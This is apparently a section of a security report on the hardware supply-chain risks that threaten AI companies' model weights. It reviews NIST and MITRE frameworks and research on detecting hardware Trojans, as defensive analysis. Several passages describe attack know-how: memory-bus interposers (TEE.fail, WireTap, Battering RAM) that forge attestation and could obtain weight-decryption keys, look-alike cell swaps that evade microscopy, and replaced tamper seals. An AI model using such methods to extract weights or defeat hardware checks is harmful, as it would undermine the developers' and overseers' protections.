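| Threat source | An experienced counterfeiter who wants to make money |
| Vulnerability | The part is out of production, and buyers are unable or unwilling to make sure that they get genuine ones |
| Event | Counterfeits enter a trusted distribution chain, and staff buy and install them |
| Likelihood | High: a 25% chance a year of premature failure |
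| Impact | Moderate: one to four hours of downtime for a failure |
| Risk exposure | Medium: uptime could fall to 99.4% |
| Chosen response | Better testing, a more robust design and a search for other suppliers, for $180,000 |
| Remaining risk | Low: an 8% chance a year of failures that cause downtime |

The counterfeits look identical to the real part and cost less. Staff test one item from a delivery and store the rest. A counterfeit might work for two years, by which time the system could contain 200 of them. Uptime of 99.4% means about 53 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine hours at 99.9%.

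The company decides to spend $80,000 on stricter purchasing and testing. Trained staff will inspect parts with digital imaging, check serial numbers and signatures, and run electrical tests on a sample. Parts will stay in escrow until they pass. The company will spend another $100,000 on redundant parts for the most important paths, so that a single failure no longer stops the system.

Boyens and colleagues conclude that this response costs less than either accepting the counterfeits or redesigning the system. It is much cheaper than a redesign, at $180,000 against $1 million, but the comparison with accepting the counterfeits is less clear. They put the extra cost of parts at $160,000 over ten years, which matches 800 early failures at $200 each and is slightly less than the cost of the response. The case for the response therefore depends on repair work and outages, which they don't price.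 The $160,000 is also probably too low, because it leaves out counterfeits that replace other failed counterfeits. The form contains a slip as well. The company accepts less than a 10% chance a year of missing a 99% threshold, but an uptime of 99.4% would still meet that threshold.

These are small faults in a teaching example, and the method is sound. It requires a buyer to write down what it fears, what it would pay to prevent it and how much risk would remain. The likelihood of an implant is hard to estimate, because a good implant causes no downtime and so doesn't leave the record of failures that counterfeit parts eventually do. Suppose that losing its weights would cost a company $500 million, and that an implant has a 1% chance a year of leading to that loss. The exposure is then $5 million a year, and a programme costing $180,000 a year would pay for itself if it lowered the chance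 by about 0.04 percentage points. But the 1% is a guess, and if the true figure were 0.01%, even a perfect programme would cost more than it saved.

### Does any scenario involve interception?

None of the six scenarios involves intercepting equipment in transit. They cover counterfeits, a foreign government that taxes exports of circuit boards, industrial espionage at a chip plant, malware from a disgruntled employee, a manager who substitutes cheaper routers, and flaws in reused software.

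Despite this omission, Boyens and colleagues list foreign intelligence services among the sources of threats, and say they try to implant unwanted functions in systems through the supply chain. They also give the example of a supplier that puts a backdoor in a root of trust, the chip a device relies on to check that its other parts are genuine. However, the entry on intelligence services refers readers to the malware scenario, in which the culprit has no government backing and tampers only with software. For further scenarios, they recommend a 2021 report from CISA, whose working group described the threats using fields from SP 800-161.

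The espionage scenario is the closest to a hardware implant. A company that designs chips for military and aerospace systems is considering a partnership with a foreign plant, KXY. A committee estimates a 30% chance that the plant's government could secretly modify the chip, exploit an unknown flaw in it or help an ally do so. It also estimates about a 40% chance that the government would sell the technology. Existing tests include X-ray examination, material analysis, electrical tests and accelerated ageing of samples.

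| Option | Increase in cost | Reduction in impact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tracing and monitoring | 20% | 10% |
| Stricter rules on provenance and information | 20% | 20% |
| A different supplier | 40% | 80% |

On these figures, a different supplier gives by far the most protection for the money. The committee chooses a cheaper mixture of labels that are hard to copy, less information for suppliers, and provenance records throughout the chip's life. It judges that this returns the risk to its level before the partnership. That seems optimistic, because the plant itself may be making the altered chip in this scenario, and it would attach the genuine label. Such labels help against someone who swaps a chip on its way from the plant. Sharing less information is the better idea, because the scenario assumes that the foreign government would need to understand what the chip is for.

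A company could use the same form to write the missing scenario. The threat source would be a state agency that can divert freight, and the vulnerability would be the days or weeks when nobody the buyer trusts can see the servers. The response could use the controls for delivery, concealment and inspection. A security team could probably write this in an afternoon, but a team that reads only the examples may not realise they need it.

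### What the mapping to ATT&CK leaves out

The eleven controls that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps to ATT&CK's hardware supply-chain entry (T1195.003) all come from SP 800-53:

- penetration testing (CA-8)
- control of configuration changes (CM-3) and restrictions on who can make them (CM-5)
- an inventory of components (CM-8)
- authentication to cryptographic modules (IA-7)
- criticality analysis (RA-9)
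- configuration management (SA-10) and testing (SA-11) by the developer
- programs that cannot be modified (SC-34)
- fixing flaws (SI-2)
- integrity checks on software, firmware and information (SI-7)

None of the eleven controls belongs to the supply-chain, physical-protection or maintenance families. The mapping therefore leaves out the controls on provenance, tamper resistance, inspection, component authenticity and delivery, which someone worried about altered hardware would probably look for first. Three of the eleven (CA-8, IA-7 and SC-34) are missing from the summary of controls by Boyens and colleagues, and only four of the eleven are in their baseline.

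The Center for Threat-Informed Defense labels each of the eleven controls as protecting against the technique. The label is a judgement that the control is relevant, not a test result, and it does not show how much the control helps or whether the eleven together would be enough. A control missing from the mapping may still be useful. The selection leans towards things that software can check, as does ATT&CK's own advice on detecting this technique. A team that relied only on the mapping would inventory its components and verify their firmware, but would have no instructions to open a server and look inside.

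### Adapting the controls to AI hardware

Boyens and colleagues describe part of SP 800-161 as an overlay, meaning a version of SP 800-53's controls adapted to one purpose, in this case supply chains. NIST has more recently turned to control overlays for AI systems and a Cyber AI Profile. Such documents would help most against physical tampering by listing which parts of an AI server count as critical. SP 800-161 leaves that choice to each organisation, and its tamper resistance, inspection and anti-counterfeit scanning depend on it.

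A company can make the list itself. It should include accelerators, because they process the weights, and management controllers and network cards, because an implant in either could send data out. Spares for all three should get the same treatment as the originals. The company would then have to add provenance, tamper resistance and concealment to its own baseline, because NIST's omits them.

### Does the guidance only produce paperwork?

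An organisation can arguably follow much of SP 800-161 without anyone handling a server, and documents alone won't stop someone from tampering with hardware in transit. The publication calls for strategies, policies and implementation plans at the upper levels and a separate plan for each system, and it provides templates for them. In December 2025, NIST added a fillable version of the publication's questionnaire for deciding the scope of an assessment. Some controls contain little beyond planning. The entire guidance for enterprise architecture is that C-SCRM should be part of designing and maintaining it.

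Still, some of the paperwork in SP 800-161 assigns responsibility, which neither CAPEC nor ATT&CK can do. CAPEC-522 recommends inspecting components on arrival but doesn't specify whether the buyer, the courier or the data-centre manager is responsible. Under SP 800-161, the system's plan should specify this before delivery, and executives should already have funded the work.

Contracts matter even more, because they apply where the buyer has no staff. A buyer can hold a server maker to an agreement to inspect critical components and to require its subcontractors to do the same. NIST SP 800-161 also recommends that suppliers have agreements with the firms in their own supply chains to notify each other of problems. US intelligence agencies complained in 2009 that victims would not report supply-chain incidents, and a contractual duty to report is one of the few remedies a buyer can arrange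 without new laws.

An inspection duty can be met on paper alone. "Critical components inspected before use" could mean that an engineer removed the cover and compared the board with a reference photograph, or that a clerk ticked a box. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the inspection, such as dated photographs of the opened machine and a list of the serial numbers that the inspector read from the parts. Boyens and colleagues acknowledge that extra testing and documentation may raise the price. The supplier also has to agree, and may refuse when buyers are competing for scarce accelerators.

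## How does MITRE's System of Trust assess suppliers and components?

MITRE designed the System of Trust to help buyers make decisions such as whether to buy from a server maker that refuses to show evidence of its inspections. Martin (2020) described it, while it was still in development, as a way to bring together evidence about suppliers, supplies and services for the people who choose them. MITRE first showed it publicly at the 2022 RSA Conference, a security industry event, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out Supply Chain Security Prototype*.

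### From three dimensions to one question

The System of Trust organizes risks in a tree. The three dimensions at the top are suppliers (the companies), supplies (the products) and services. Each divides into top-level categories, then into narrower ones, and finally into risk factors. Most factors have measures, which are yes-or-no questions that help an assessor decide whether the risk is present. Version 1.4.1 of the catalogue, MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025), has 701 risk factors, 1,363 measures and 243 categories.

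| Dimension | Top-level categories |
|---|---|
| Suppliers | Financial stability, organisational security, susceptibility to attack, quality culture, organisational effectiveness, ethics, external influences |
| Supplies | Malicious taint, counterfeits, hygiene, availability |
| Services | Quality, resilience, security, integrity |

Malicious taint is MITRE's term for changes to a product that are meant to cause harm. Hygiene covers ordinary quality and security, such as whether a product meets its specification.

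A buyer of GPU servers could start at supplies and go down through counterfeits, technical authenticity and computer hardware to a factor about devices that contain a suspect or confirmed counterfeit component. One measure for this factor is whether an authoritative body has reported a counterfeit GPU in one of the manufacturer's devices. MITRE's example of such a body is the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which NIST also recommends.

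For some yes-or-no measures a yes is good, and for others it is bad, so an assessor cannot simply count the yeses. For example, it is good if a foundry restricts access to its fabrication areas, but bad if a company does "not require the use of tamper-evident packaging". Other measures divide a number into bands, such as a profit margin below zero, from zero to 10%, or above 10%.

MITRE's older descriptions give 14 top-level categories, as its *System of Trust Framework* still does, but a summary by MITRE (2025) gives 15. The extra one is almost certainly supply availability, because the text of MITRE's *SoT Body of Knowledge* mentions three categories for supplies, while the table that follows has four, with availability last. This category covers shortages and obsolete parts. It does not deal with tampering directly, but it is still relevant because an obsolete part exposed the fictitious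 company in NIST's scenario to counterfeits.

### Which factors concern altered hardware?

The factors most relevant to AI hardware are unevenly developed. The table shows how many factors each group has in version 1.4.1 and how many of those have at least one measure.

| Group | Examples of risk factors | Factors | With a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| External influences | Foreign owners; a foreign government coercing the supplier | 18 | 17 |
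| Counterfeits | Markings that differ from a genuine sample; an unauthorised factory shift | 42 | 31 |
| Malicious taint (all) | Insecure chip fabrication; chips that do not match their design | 50 | 24 |
| Malicious taint: transport and storage | Custody procedures that logistics staff do not know or follow | 4 | 1 |
| Malicious taint: packaging | Boxes, pallets or containers without anti-tamper measures | 10 | 3 |
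| Malicious taint: maintenance | Repair firms that charge suspiciously little | 4 | 0 |
| Tamper tolerance | Hardware that cannot resist tampering or prove that it started up correctly | 5 | 0 |

The System of Trust has no separate factor for interception in transit among its factors for malicious taint or counterfeits. The closest is RF-96, "Chips may be tainted or maliciously tampered with", which MITRE defines to include interception of chips between production and delivery. However, MITRE places RF-96 under manufacturing and combines interception with tampering at the factory. The factor covers only chips, not boards or servers, and has no measures, so an assessor who wants to know whether someone could have opened a crate at a freight depot would have to write the questions.

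The four factors for transport and storage are sensible. One covers goods that need extra security but end up mixed with ordinary products or in an unbonded warehouse. However, the only measure for all four is whether the company uses a transportation management system, which is software for planning and tracking shipments. A company could use such software and still leave a pallet unguarded overnight.

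The questions about packaging are better, and include whether the contract requires shrink wrap and whether the company inspects what it receives from its own suppliers. MITRE repeats these five questions for boxes, pallets and shipping containers. They would help against theft or careless handling in a warehouse, but probably not against the NSA, whose staff repacked the equipment after adding their implants.

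MITRE also places a supplier's transport security under organisational security, a category it defines in terms of the supplier's capabilities, policies and practices. This category can therefore help a buyer judge how carefully a company usually ships its servers, but not what happened to a particular server.

The System of Trust spreads hardware provenance over several factors, including products made in a "country of concern", subcomponents that come from one, and board makers that receive tainted chips from their own suppliers. Software provenance has its own category, which includes a measure of whether a software bill of materials exists. The categories for malicious taint and counterfeits have no measure for a hardware bill of materials, the equivalent list of a server's parts.

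The System of Trust covers foreign control in much more detail. The factor for foreign ownership alone has 13 measures, which distinguish majority stakes from small ones and trusted countries from untrusted ones. Others cover foreign income, joint patents and the nationality of important stakeholders. One reason may be that assessors can often find the answers in public records. Another may be that MITRE started from material that included 295 policies, laws and regulations on supply-chain security, spanning more than 70 years.

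Some factors will not help a buyer of AI hardware choose between suppliers. One measure is whether the foundry belongs to the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry Program, and the answer will usually be the same for every leading accelerator. MITRE also has two nearly identical factors about this programme, one under malicious taint and one under hygiene, so a careless assessor could count the same fact twice. Another measure is whether the product is available on the grey market. Nvidia's accelerators are, because people smuggle them, but this is weak evidence against a server that comes directly from the manufacturer.

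### How does a buyer tailor an assessment?

Few buyers could answer all 1,363 questions, and MITRE accepts that the full collection can be "unworkably large". An assessment therefore uses a profile, a selection of risks for a particular purpose. For example, the catalogue covers roller bearings and valves, which an AI company could leave out of its profile.

The assessor starts from an existing profile or answers a few questions about the product, service or supplier. According to MITRE, the assessor then adjusts the selection of factors to fit the organisation's concerns, time, resources and legal powers, answers the measures and scores the results. MITRE has drafted one example profile, for organisations that are highly sensitive to foreign influence. An AI company worried about interdiction would need a different profile, with most of the factors for transport, packaging, maintenance and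 tamper tolerance, and would have to supply many of the measures itself.

MITRE suggests gathering evidence from public filings, sanctions lists, news of indictments, questionnaires that suppliers fill in, and restricted information such as intelligence. A certificate from a trusted third party can also provide evidence about a supplier's facilities. It would be weak evidence about delivery, because an interceptor gets the server after it has left those facilities.

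Several measures about factory security ask whether a supplier has "significant nonconformance findings" from an assessment against ISA 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. A supplier that has never been assessed has no findings, so answering no, though literally correct, would make it look safe. The assessor should leave the question unanswered and ask for the assessment report.

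### A worked example

MITRE's *Scoring Risk* describes the aims of the scoring method but contains no formula. The following example uses simple averages and invented numbers.

In a fictitious example, an AI company is considering a server supplier. The profile has 20 risk factors, five from each of four categories. The assessors score each factor from 0 (no sign of risk) to 100 (a grave risk) and weight all the factors equally. The supplier scores 10 on each of 19 factors. It scores 90 on the last because its freight company's staff do not know the chain-of-custody procedures, which should record who holds the servers at each point.

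| Category | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stability | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| External influences | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Counterfeits | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Malicious taint | 10, 10, 10, 10, 90 | 26 |
| All 20 factors | | 14 |

A manager who saw only the overall score of 14 would probably approve the supplier. A competitor with a score of 20 on every factor would look worse, although its servers would be much harder to intercept.

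Changing the weights has a limited effect. If the company gives custody five times the weight of any other factor, the average for malicious taint rises to 54, but the overall score is still only 27. To bring the overall score to 50, custody would need 19 times the weight, as much as all the other factors together. In a profile with 200 factors, it would need 199 times the weight, so a longer assessment makes it easier to miss one grave risk, even though it seems more thorough.

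Missing answers can be just as misleading. Suppose the supplier refuses to describe its custody procedures, so the assessors can score only 19 of the 20 factors. With equal weights, MITRE's method would give a completion figure of 95% and a range of possible overall scores from 9.5 to 14.5. Both results look reassuring, even though the missing answer is the one that matters most for interdiction.

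### Does the method guard against this?

MITRE warns that low-risk findings can dilute a few strong ones, and says a score must not hide risks critical to the organisation. It says it is "addressing" this problem.

One safeguard is to keep the top-level categories separate. According to MITRE's *SoT Assessment*, they "do not easily or usefully combine", since a supplier's healthy finances do not make up for tainted goods. MITRE recommends presenting the results as nested radar charts, with one spoke for each category and text that explains the evidence. In the example, the manager would see a 26 for malicious taint next to three 10s, which is a clearer warning than a single combined score of 14.

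This does not prevent dilution inside a category. If the company assessed all 50 factors for malicious taint and gave the other 49 a 10, the category's average would be less than 12. The smaller chart for transport and storage would show a 30, but the manager would have to look at that chart, and even a 30 does not look alarming.

MITRE also advises buyers to work out which risks would be a "showstopper". This is the better safeguard if a buyer turns it into a rule. The AI company could decide in advance that any custody score above 70, or a refusal to answer, stops the purchase until the supplier fixes the problem, whatever the average is. MITRE's accounts of scoring and assessment do not include such a rule, so the buyer has to write it.

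Buyers can also adjust the weights to suit their own concerns. Siddiqui, Thapa and colleagues (2024), in *Elevating Software Trust*, criticise risk scores with fixed weights as inflexible and propose a software scoring method that adapts to data. MITRE's adjustable weights avoid part of this criticism, but they also let a manager who already prefers a supplier play down its worst result. Setting the weights before anyone sees the answers would prevent this. Companies that use different weights also cannot compare their scores, which is awkward for a framework that aims at consistency, though shared profiles should help.

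A score summarises the assessors' answers and the importance they chose to give them. It is not a probability, so a score of 14 does not mean a 14% chance of receiving an altered server. MITRE describes the method as a step towards "probabilistic risk assessment", but in its account of assessments it acknowledges a general lack of historical statistics on supply-chain security.

### The Risk Model Manager and its community

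MITRE's web application for the System of Trust is called the Risk Model Manager. According to MITRE's *Risk Model Manager (RMM)*, it has four modes, for viewing the catalogue, editing it, tailoring it into profiles and carrying out assessments. An organisation sets permissions for its staff, so that one person can edit a profile while another can only review the results.

Dark Reading reported that organisations could use the prototype to assess suppliers and customise the content. People who register with MITRE can read the catalogue and profiles but can no longer assess a supplier in the tool. MITRE limits the public version because evaluations quickly become sensitive, and it suggests that organisations export a profile and assess suppliers on their own systems. This is good advice for an AI company, because a list of its suppliers' weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

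MITRE launched a community group with 30 members in March 2023, according to a MITRE press release (2023). In Help Net Security's *MITRE's System of Trust risk model manager improves supply chain resiliency*, Martin asked organisations to contribute their own lists of risks and ways to measure them. The group later grew to more than 40 organisations, including Intel, Micron, Microsoft, Dell and Cisco, and MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge Risk Catalog v1.3* incorporated their suggestions. Their knowledge of hardware supply chains is valuable, but some of them are also suppliers that buyers would use the framework to assess, so they have little reason to propose questions they would answer badly.

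Membership shows interest, but it does not show that a company chooses its suppliers this way or that the scores are accurate. A proper test would score suppliers later found to have sold altered or counterfeit equipment, using only what was known beforehand, and compare their scores with those of suppliers that had no such problems. This might be possible for counterfeits, since there are court cases to work from. For implants, there are too few confirmed cases, and nobody can be sure that the suppliers in the comparison group have not sold compromised equipment.

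### Reasons for distrust and signs of tampering

Unlike a kill chain or a CAPEC execution flow, the System of Trust does not describe the steps of an attack. If an assessment shows that a server maker has worrying foreign owners, the buyer has a reason to inspect its servers more closely but does not know whether to examine the management controller, the network card or the packaging.

Counterfeits are the main exception. MITRE gives inspectors detailed signs to look for, such as misspelled words, faded colours, traces of an older part number, and X-rays that show missing wires or chips of different sizes from the same batch. An inspector could check for these with little further preparation. The checks would catch a used chip relabelled as new, but an attacker can add an implant to a genuine board without changing its labels.

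Most of the measures for deliberate alterations call for evidence without explaining how to get it. One measure is whether testing shows that a packaged chip provides "only its intended functionality". This is the right question, but a supplier could honestly answer yes after thorough testing and still ship a chip with a hidden trigger.

Two factors under hygiene correspond to the kill chain's sixth step, command and control. The assessor asks whether the product sends data to a country of concern and whether it takes commands from one. An operator can check both by monitoring the network, which could reveal an implant after installation. However, attackers could pass both checks by renting a server in a friendly country.

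The framework should work best when the seller is the problem. A buyer who used it on Onur Aksoy's businesses would have had to identify their owners, check whether counterfeits of the products were on the grey market, and compare the boards with genuine ones. Any of these steps might have exposed the fraud. But even a perfect assessment of an honest manufacturer would not have exposed the NSA's interdiction.

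## Do the recommended checks find altered hardware?

A buyer who trusts the manufacturer but not the delivery process has to examine the server itself. CAPEC, SP 800-161 and the System of Trust all recommend inspections, but they give no figures for how often an inspection finds an altered part. Researchers have measured this mostly in laboratory tests of chips.

### Comparing a chip with its design file

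In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues published a test of whether an electron microscope can reveal changes to a chip. They had the design files and finished chips for four designs, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations (smaller numbers mean smaller, more tightly packed circuits). The team could not alter the finished chips, so one member made small changes to the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The others then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

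The researchers stripped the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took several thousand images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare the images with the files. The software checked more than 1.5 million standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each carry out one logical operation. It found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged about 500 untouched cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

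In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a new method. The table compares the two methods on the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six per chip.

| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
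| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

On the 28-nanometre chip, fewer than 1% of the alarms in 2023 corresponded to real changes. The new method missed no changes, but it did badly on the 65-nanometre images. It recognises cells by the chip's vertical connections, and it mistook bright spots in those images for connections.

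The method caught all 24 changes, but it might miss a skilled attacker's changes, because Puschner's team chose the replacement cells at random and an attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that have the same width but do different things. They found five pairs with identical patterns of connections at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. At 65 nanometres, the other generation tested, the closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites, so one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

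A sharper microscope of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs, because their connections are in the same places. Imaging that reveals how the manufacturer treated the silicon might distinguish them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

They also designed a backdoor to show what such swaps could do. Two swaps at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, were enough to make a simulated processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. Nobody manufactured the altered chip. This backdoor would be obvious to anyone who tested whether an ordinary program could reach protected memory. A version that waited for a trigger would be harder to find but need many more swaps.

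Designers can remedy this with little overhead. Leaving nine cell types out of the 28-nanometre design increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble any legitimate cell in the design. A company that buys accelerators can't make this change itself, though it can ask Nvidia or AMD to do so.

Checking an AI accelerator would be harder than checking any of these four chips. Leading accelerators are made on much finer processes than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even more alike as they shrink. Accelerators are also far larger. At the 2023 false-alarm rate of about one in 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce some 330,000 false alarms. The buyer also does not have the design file, so only the designer or someone it trusts could do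 the comparison.

The process also destroys the chip. This matters less if an attacker changed the design at the foundry, because every chip made from that design has the same fault and examining one could reveal it. It matters a great deal for interdiction, where an attacker may have altered only one server in 10,000. A buyer who destroys ten of those servers at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the altered one.

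### Seals, visual inspection and X-rays

Tamper-evident packaging costs much less than a microscope and leaves the server intact. A seal can show that somebody opened a crate carelessly, or that a thief removed something. It cannot reveal a change made before the factory sealed the crate, and it offers little protection against an interceptor who can replace the seal with a convincing copy. The buyer can make copying harder by using seals with a random pattern, if the factory photographs each one and sends the pictures separately.

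There is little public evidence on how well tamper detection works. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) attributes the scarcity of published research partly to companies keeping their designs secret. It also cites researchers who defeated the tamper detection in payment terminals with fine needles. A newer approach measures how radio waves travel inside a case, since opening the case or adding an object changes the signal. Earlier research showed that this is feasible in a running server.

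An enclosure around the accelerator could do more than a seal on a crate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes hardware for checking that AI developers follow agreed rules, argues that evidence of tampering is enough for some purposes, because nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. But for a company worried about theft, tampering with even one device matters, so the enclosure could disable the accelerator before an attacker can extract its secret keys.

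An alarm that needs electricity may not work while a server is in a crate, however, because the server has no mains power there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that avoids this problem. The device derives a key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so cutting into the enclosure should change or destroy the key. The device then could not decrypt its stored data when the buyer switched it on. This could protect secrets loaded at the factory, but somebody would have to build the enclosure into the product first.

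Even if the packaging is intact, an inspector can open the machine and compare it with a photograph. This is a good way to find an extra circuit board or a device plugged in between two parts. It will not reveal a look-alike chip, as Areno warned, or anything inside a chip's package.

X-rays can show some of what the package hides, including the signs of counterfeiting that MITRE lists. These signs are much easier to spot with a reference image of a good part. But ordinary X-ray equipment cannot show whether one of a chip's billions of tiny circuits has changed. According to Dorschel and colleagues, existing non-destructive methods either have limited resolution or need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) quotes a judgement that X-ray imaging of a chip's complete wiring is promising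 but at an early stage.

### Comparing a device with a known good one

An inspector can also compare a device's electrical behaviour with that of a known good device, which researchers call a golden sample. An altered part may draw slightly more power or give off different signals even if it looks normal.

Buyers of commercial chips usually have no golden sample. *COVERT* (2026) points out that existing tests for hardware Trojans assume the tester has a trustworthy reference, full access to the design, or permission to change the design to make it easier to check. A company that buys finished processors has none of these. It could keep one accelerator as a reference, but would not know whether that one was unaltered.

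An AI company has an unusual advantage because it buys thousands of supposedly identical boards, so it can compare them with each other and investigate any that stand out. COVERT cites earlier research that grouped chips by their power use to find suspicious ones without a golden sample. This comparison suits interdiction, where only a few boards should differ from the rest. It would fail if a foundry had altered every board in the same way, which is when destroying a single chip is most useful.

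*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) gives some of the clearest figures for power measurements. The detection software was trained only on power recordings of a device running genuine firmware, then tested on recordings of tampered firmware. The results depend on how many false alarms the tester accepts.

| Type of tampering | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
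|---|---|---|
| Mixture of malicious firmware | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Subtle change to encrypted output | 53% | 70% |

Crude changes, such as an added delay, were easy to find even at the lower false-alarm rate. An attacker would presumably prefer subtle changes, which the software missed almost half the time at a 1% false-alarm rate. The figures also come from one device in one session. Boards differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them, so the method might raise more false alarms in a warehouse full of servers. The experiment changed firmware, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would find an added chip.

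*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a golden sample. It describes holding a small probe over a reprogrammable chip that runs an encryption circuit and looking for unusual patterns in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The test used four Trojans, including one that leaks information, and produces a degree of confidence instead of a pass or fail. The method looks for the moments when a Trojan switches on, so it would probably miss one that stays inactive throughout the test. An AI accelerator is also much bigger and busier than the test circuit, so it has more activity that could mask a Trojan.

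Someone could also hide a change where an accelerator's processor and memory connect. These are separate pieces of silicon, called chiplets, joined by a layer called an interposer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns of risks at these joints as well as inside the chips. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes using one trusted chiplet to check its neighbours. The trusted chiplet creates small electrical disturbances in the power supply they share, measures the response, and compares it with an earlier reference measurement. This is meant to reveal even passive changes, which need not be switched on to be detected. Someone has to take the reference measurement before an attacker can reach the device. The manufacturer could do so at the end of packaging, but this would not help a buyer who distrusts the packaging plant.

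### Parts lists and signed certificates

A hardware bill of materials lists the parts in a server, ideally with each part's maker and serial number. A technician who finds a strange chip on a board needs this list to know that the chip doesn't belong there. The list can also show that a server contains a part with a known flaw or from a supplier the buyer wants to avoid.

A parts list describes what should be in the machine, so someone still has to inspect the machine itself. If the list includes a network card but not the card's components, an inspector cannot use the list to recognise an extra chip on the card. The list also cannot show that someone has altered a listed part without changing its label. Mismatches will also be common without any tampering, because some assemblers will substitute parts without updating the list.

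A platform certificate makes the list harder to forge and lets software do part of the checking. The manufacturer records the server's main components, signs the record, and ties it to a security chip on the board that holds a secret key. When the server arrives, the buyer's software reads the identifiers the components report and compares them with the signed record. A mismatch could mean that someone swapped a drive or a memory module in transit.

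NIST demonstrated this approach in a project whose final guide, SP 1800-34, appeared in December 2022. *Supply Chain Assurance* (Grayson, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project uses commercial and open-source tools to record a device's components in a form that others can verify cryptographically. The checks continue after the customer starts using the device, so they can also cover repairs.

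The guide defines a delivered device as having integrity if it is genuine and every change to it was authorised and expected, as quoted by Eclypsium, a security company that took part in the project. The software can only partly establish this. It checks the identities that components report, but a cable or a simple electronic part has no identity to report, and an implant can be designed not to report its presence. An attacker may also be able to copy the serial number of the part they replace. If the tampering happened before the manufacturer signed the record, the certificate will identify the altered machine as genuine.

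SP 1800-34 demonstrates that a company can build such a system, but it does not measure how many altered servers the system would catch. AI data centres would also have to keep their certificates up to date. Where parts fail every day, each authorised replacement causes a mismatch until someone records it, and a team that sees dozens of harmless mismatches a week may stop investigating them.

### Attestation on AI accelerators

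Unlike platform certificates, which identify the parts in a server, attestation covers what those parts are running. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts strongly emphasized as a protection, depends on attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that the trusted execution environment can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes how this works on Nvidia's H100:

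1. A root of trust built into the accelerator starts a chain of checks on its firmware and records a measurement, or digital fingerprint, of what it loads.
2. The accelerator opens a secure session with its driver, which runs in a trusted environment on the server's main processor.
3. The accelerator produces a signed report of the measurements, which the customer can compare with the expected values.

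The H100 also encrypts the data that passes between it and the main processor, which should defeat the Hermes attack.

Altered firmware should produce wrong measurements or stop the accelerator from starting. But an altered circuit may do neither, so the accelerator could sign a report with correct measurements even though its chip is compromised.

The accelerator's protection also depends on the main processor. Intel recommends checking both together because attestation of the accelerator alone is less secure. Outsiders find it hard to judge how good the whole system is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together its workings from "fragmented and incomplete information". Only some driver software was open source, and the paper offers only reasoned speculation about some components. It also identifies weaknesses, which were reported to Nvidia.

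### Cheap devices on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the main processors this system depends on. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Reported cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Less than €50 | Access to protected memory |
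| WireTap | Intel, with an older type of memory | Physical access to the server | Less than $1,000 | Broke Intel's attestation |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with current memory | Physical access and control of the operating system's core | Less than $1,000 | Took attestation keys and passed Nvidia's checks without protection |

People had assumed that only a rich laboratory could do this. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for similar equipment. They built theirs from second-hand parts and consider it within reach of hobbyists. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap's equipment was also second-hand. The cost would no longer exclude an OC1 attacker on RAND's scale, although the skill and server access required still might.

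For an AI company, TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three. The stolen keys came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, Chuang and colleagues could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running programs with no protection. If a company releases the key to its encrypted weights only to servers that pass attestation, an attacker who can forge the attestation may receive that key.

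Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It had said in 2021 that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against people with physical access. AMD takes the same position in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and does not plan a fix.

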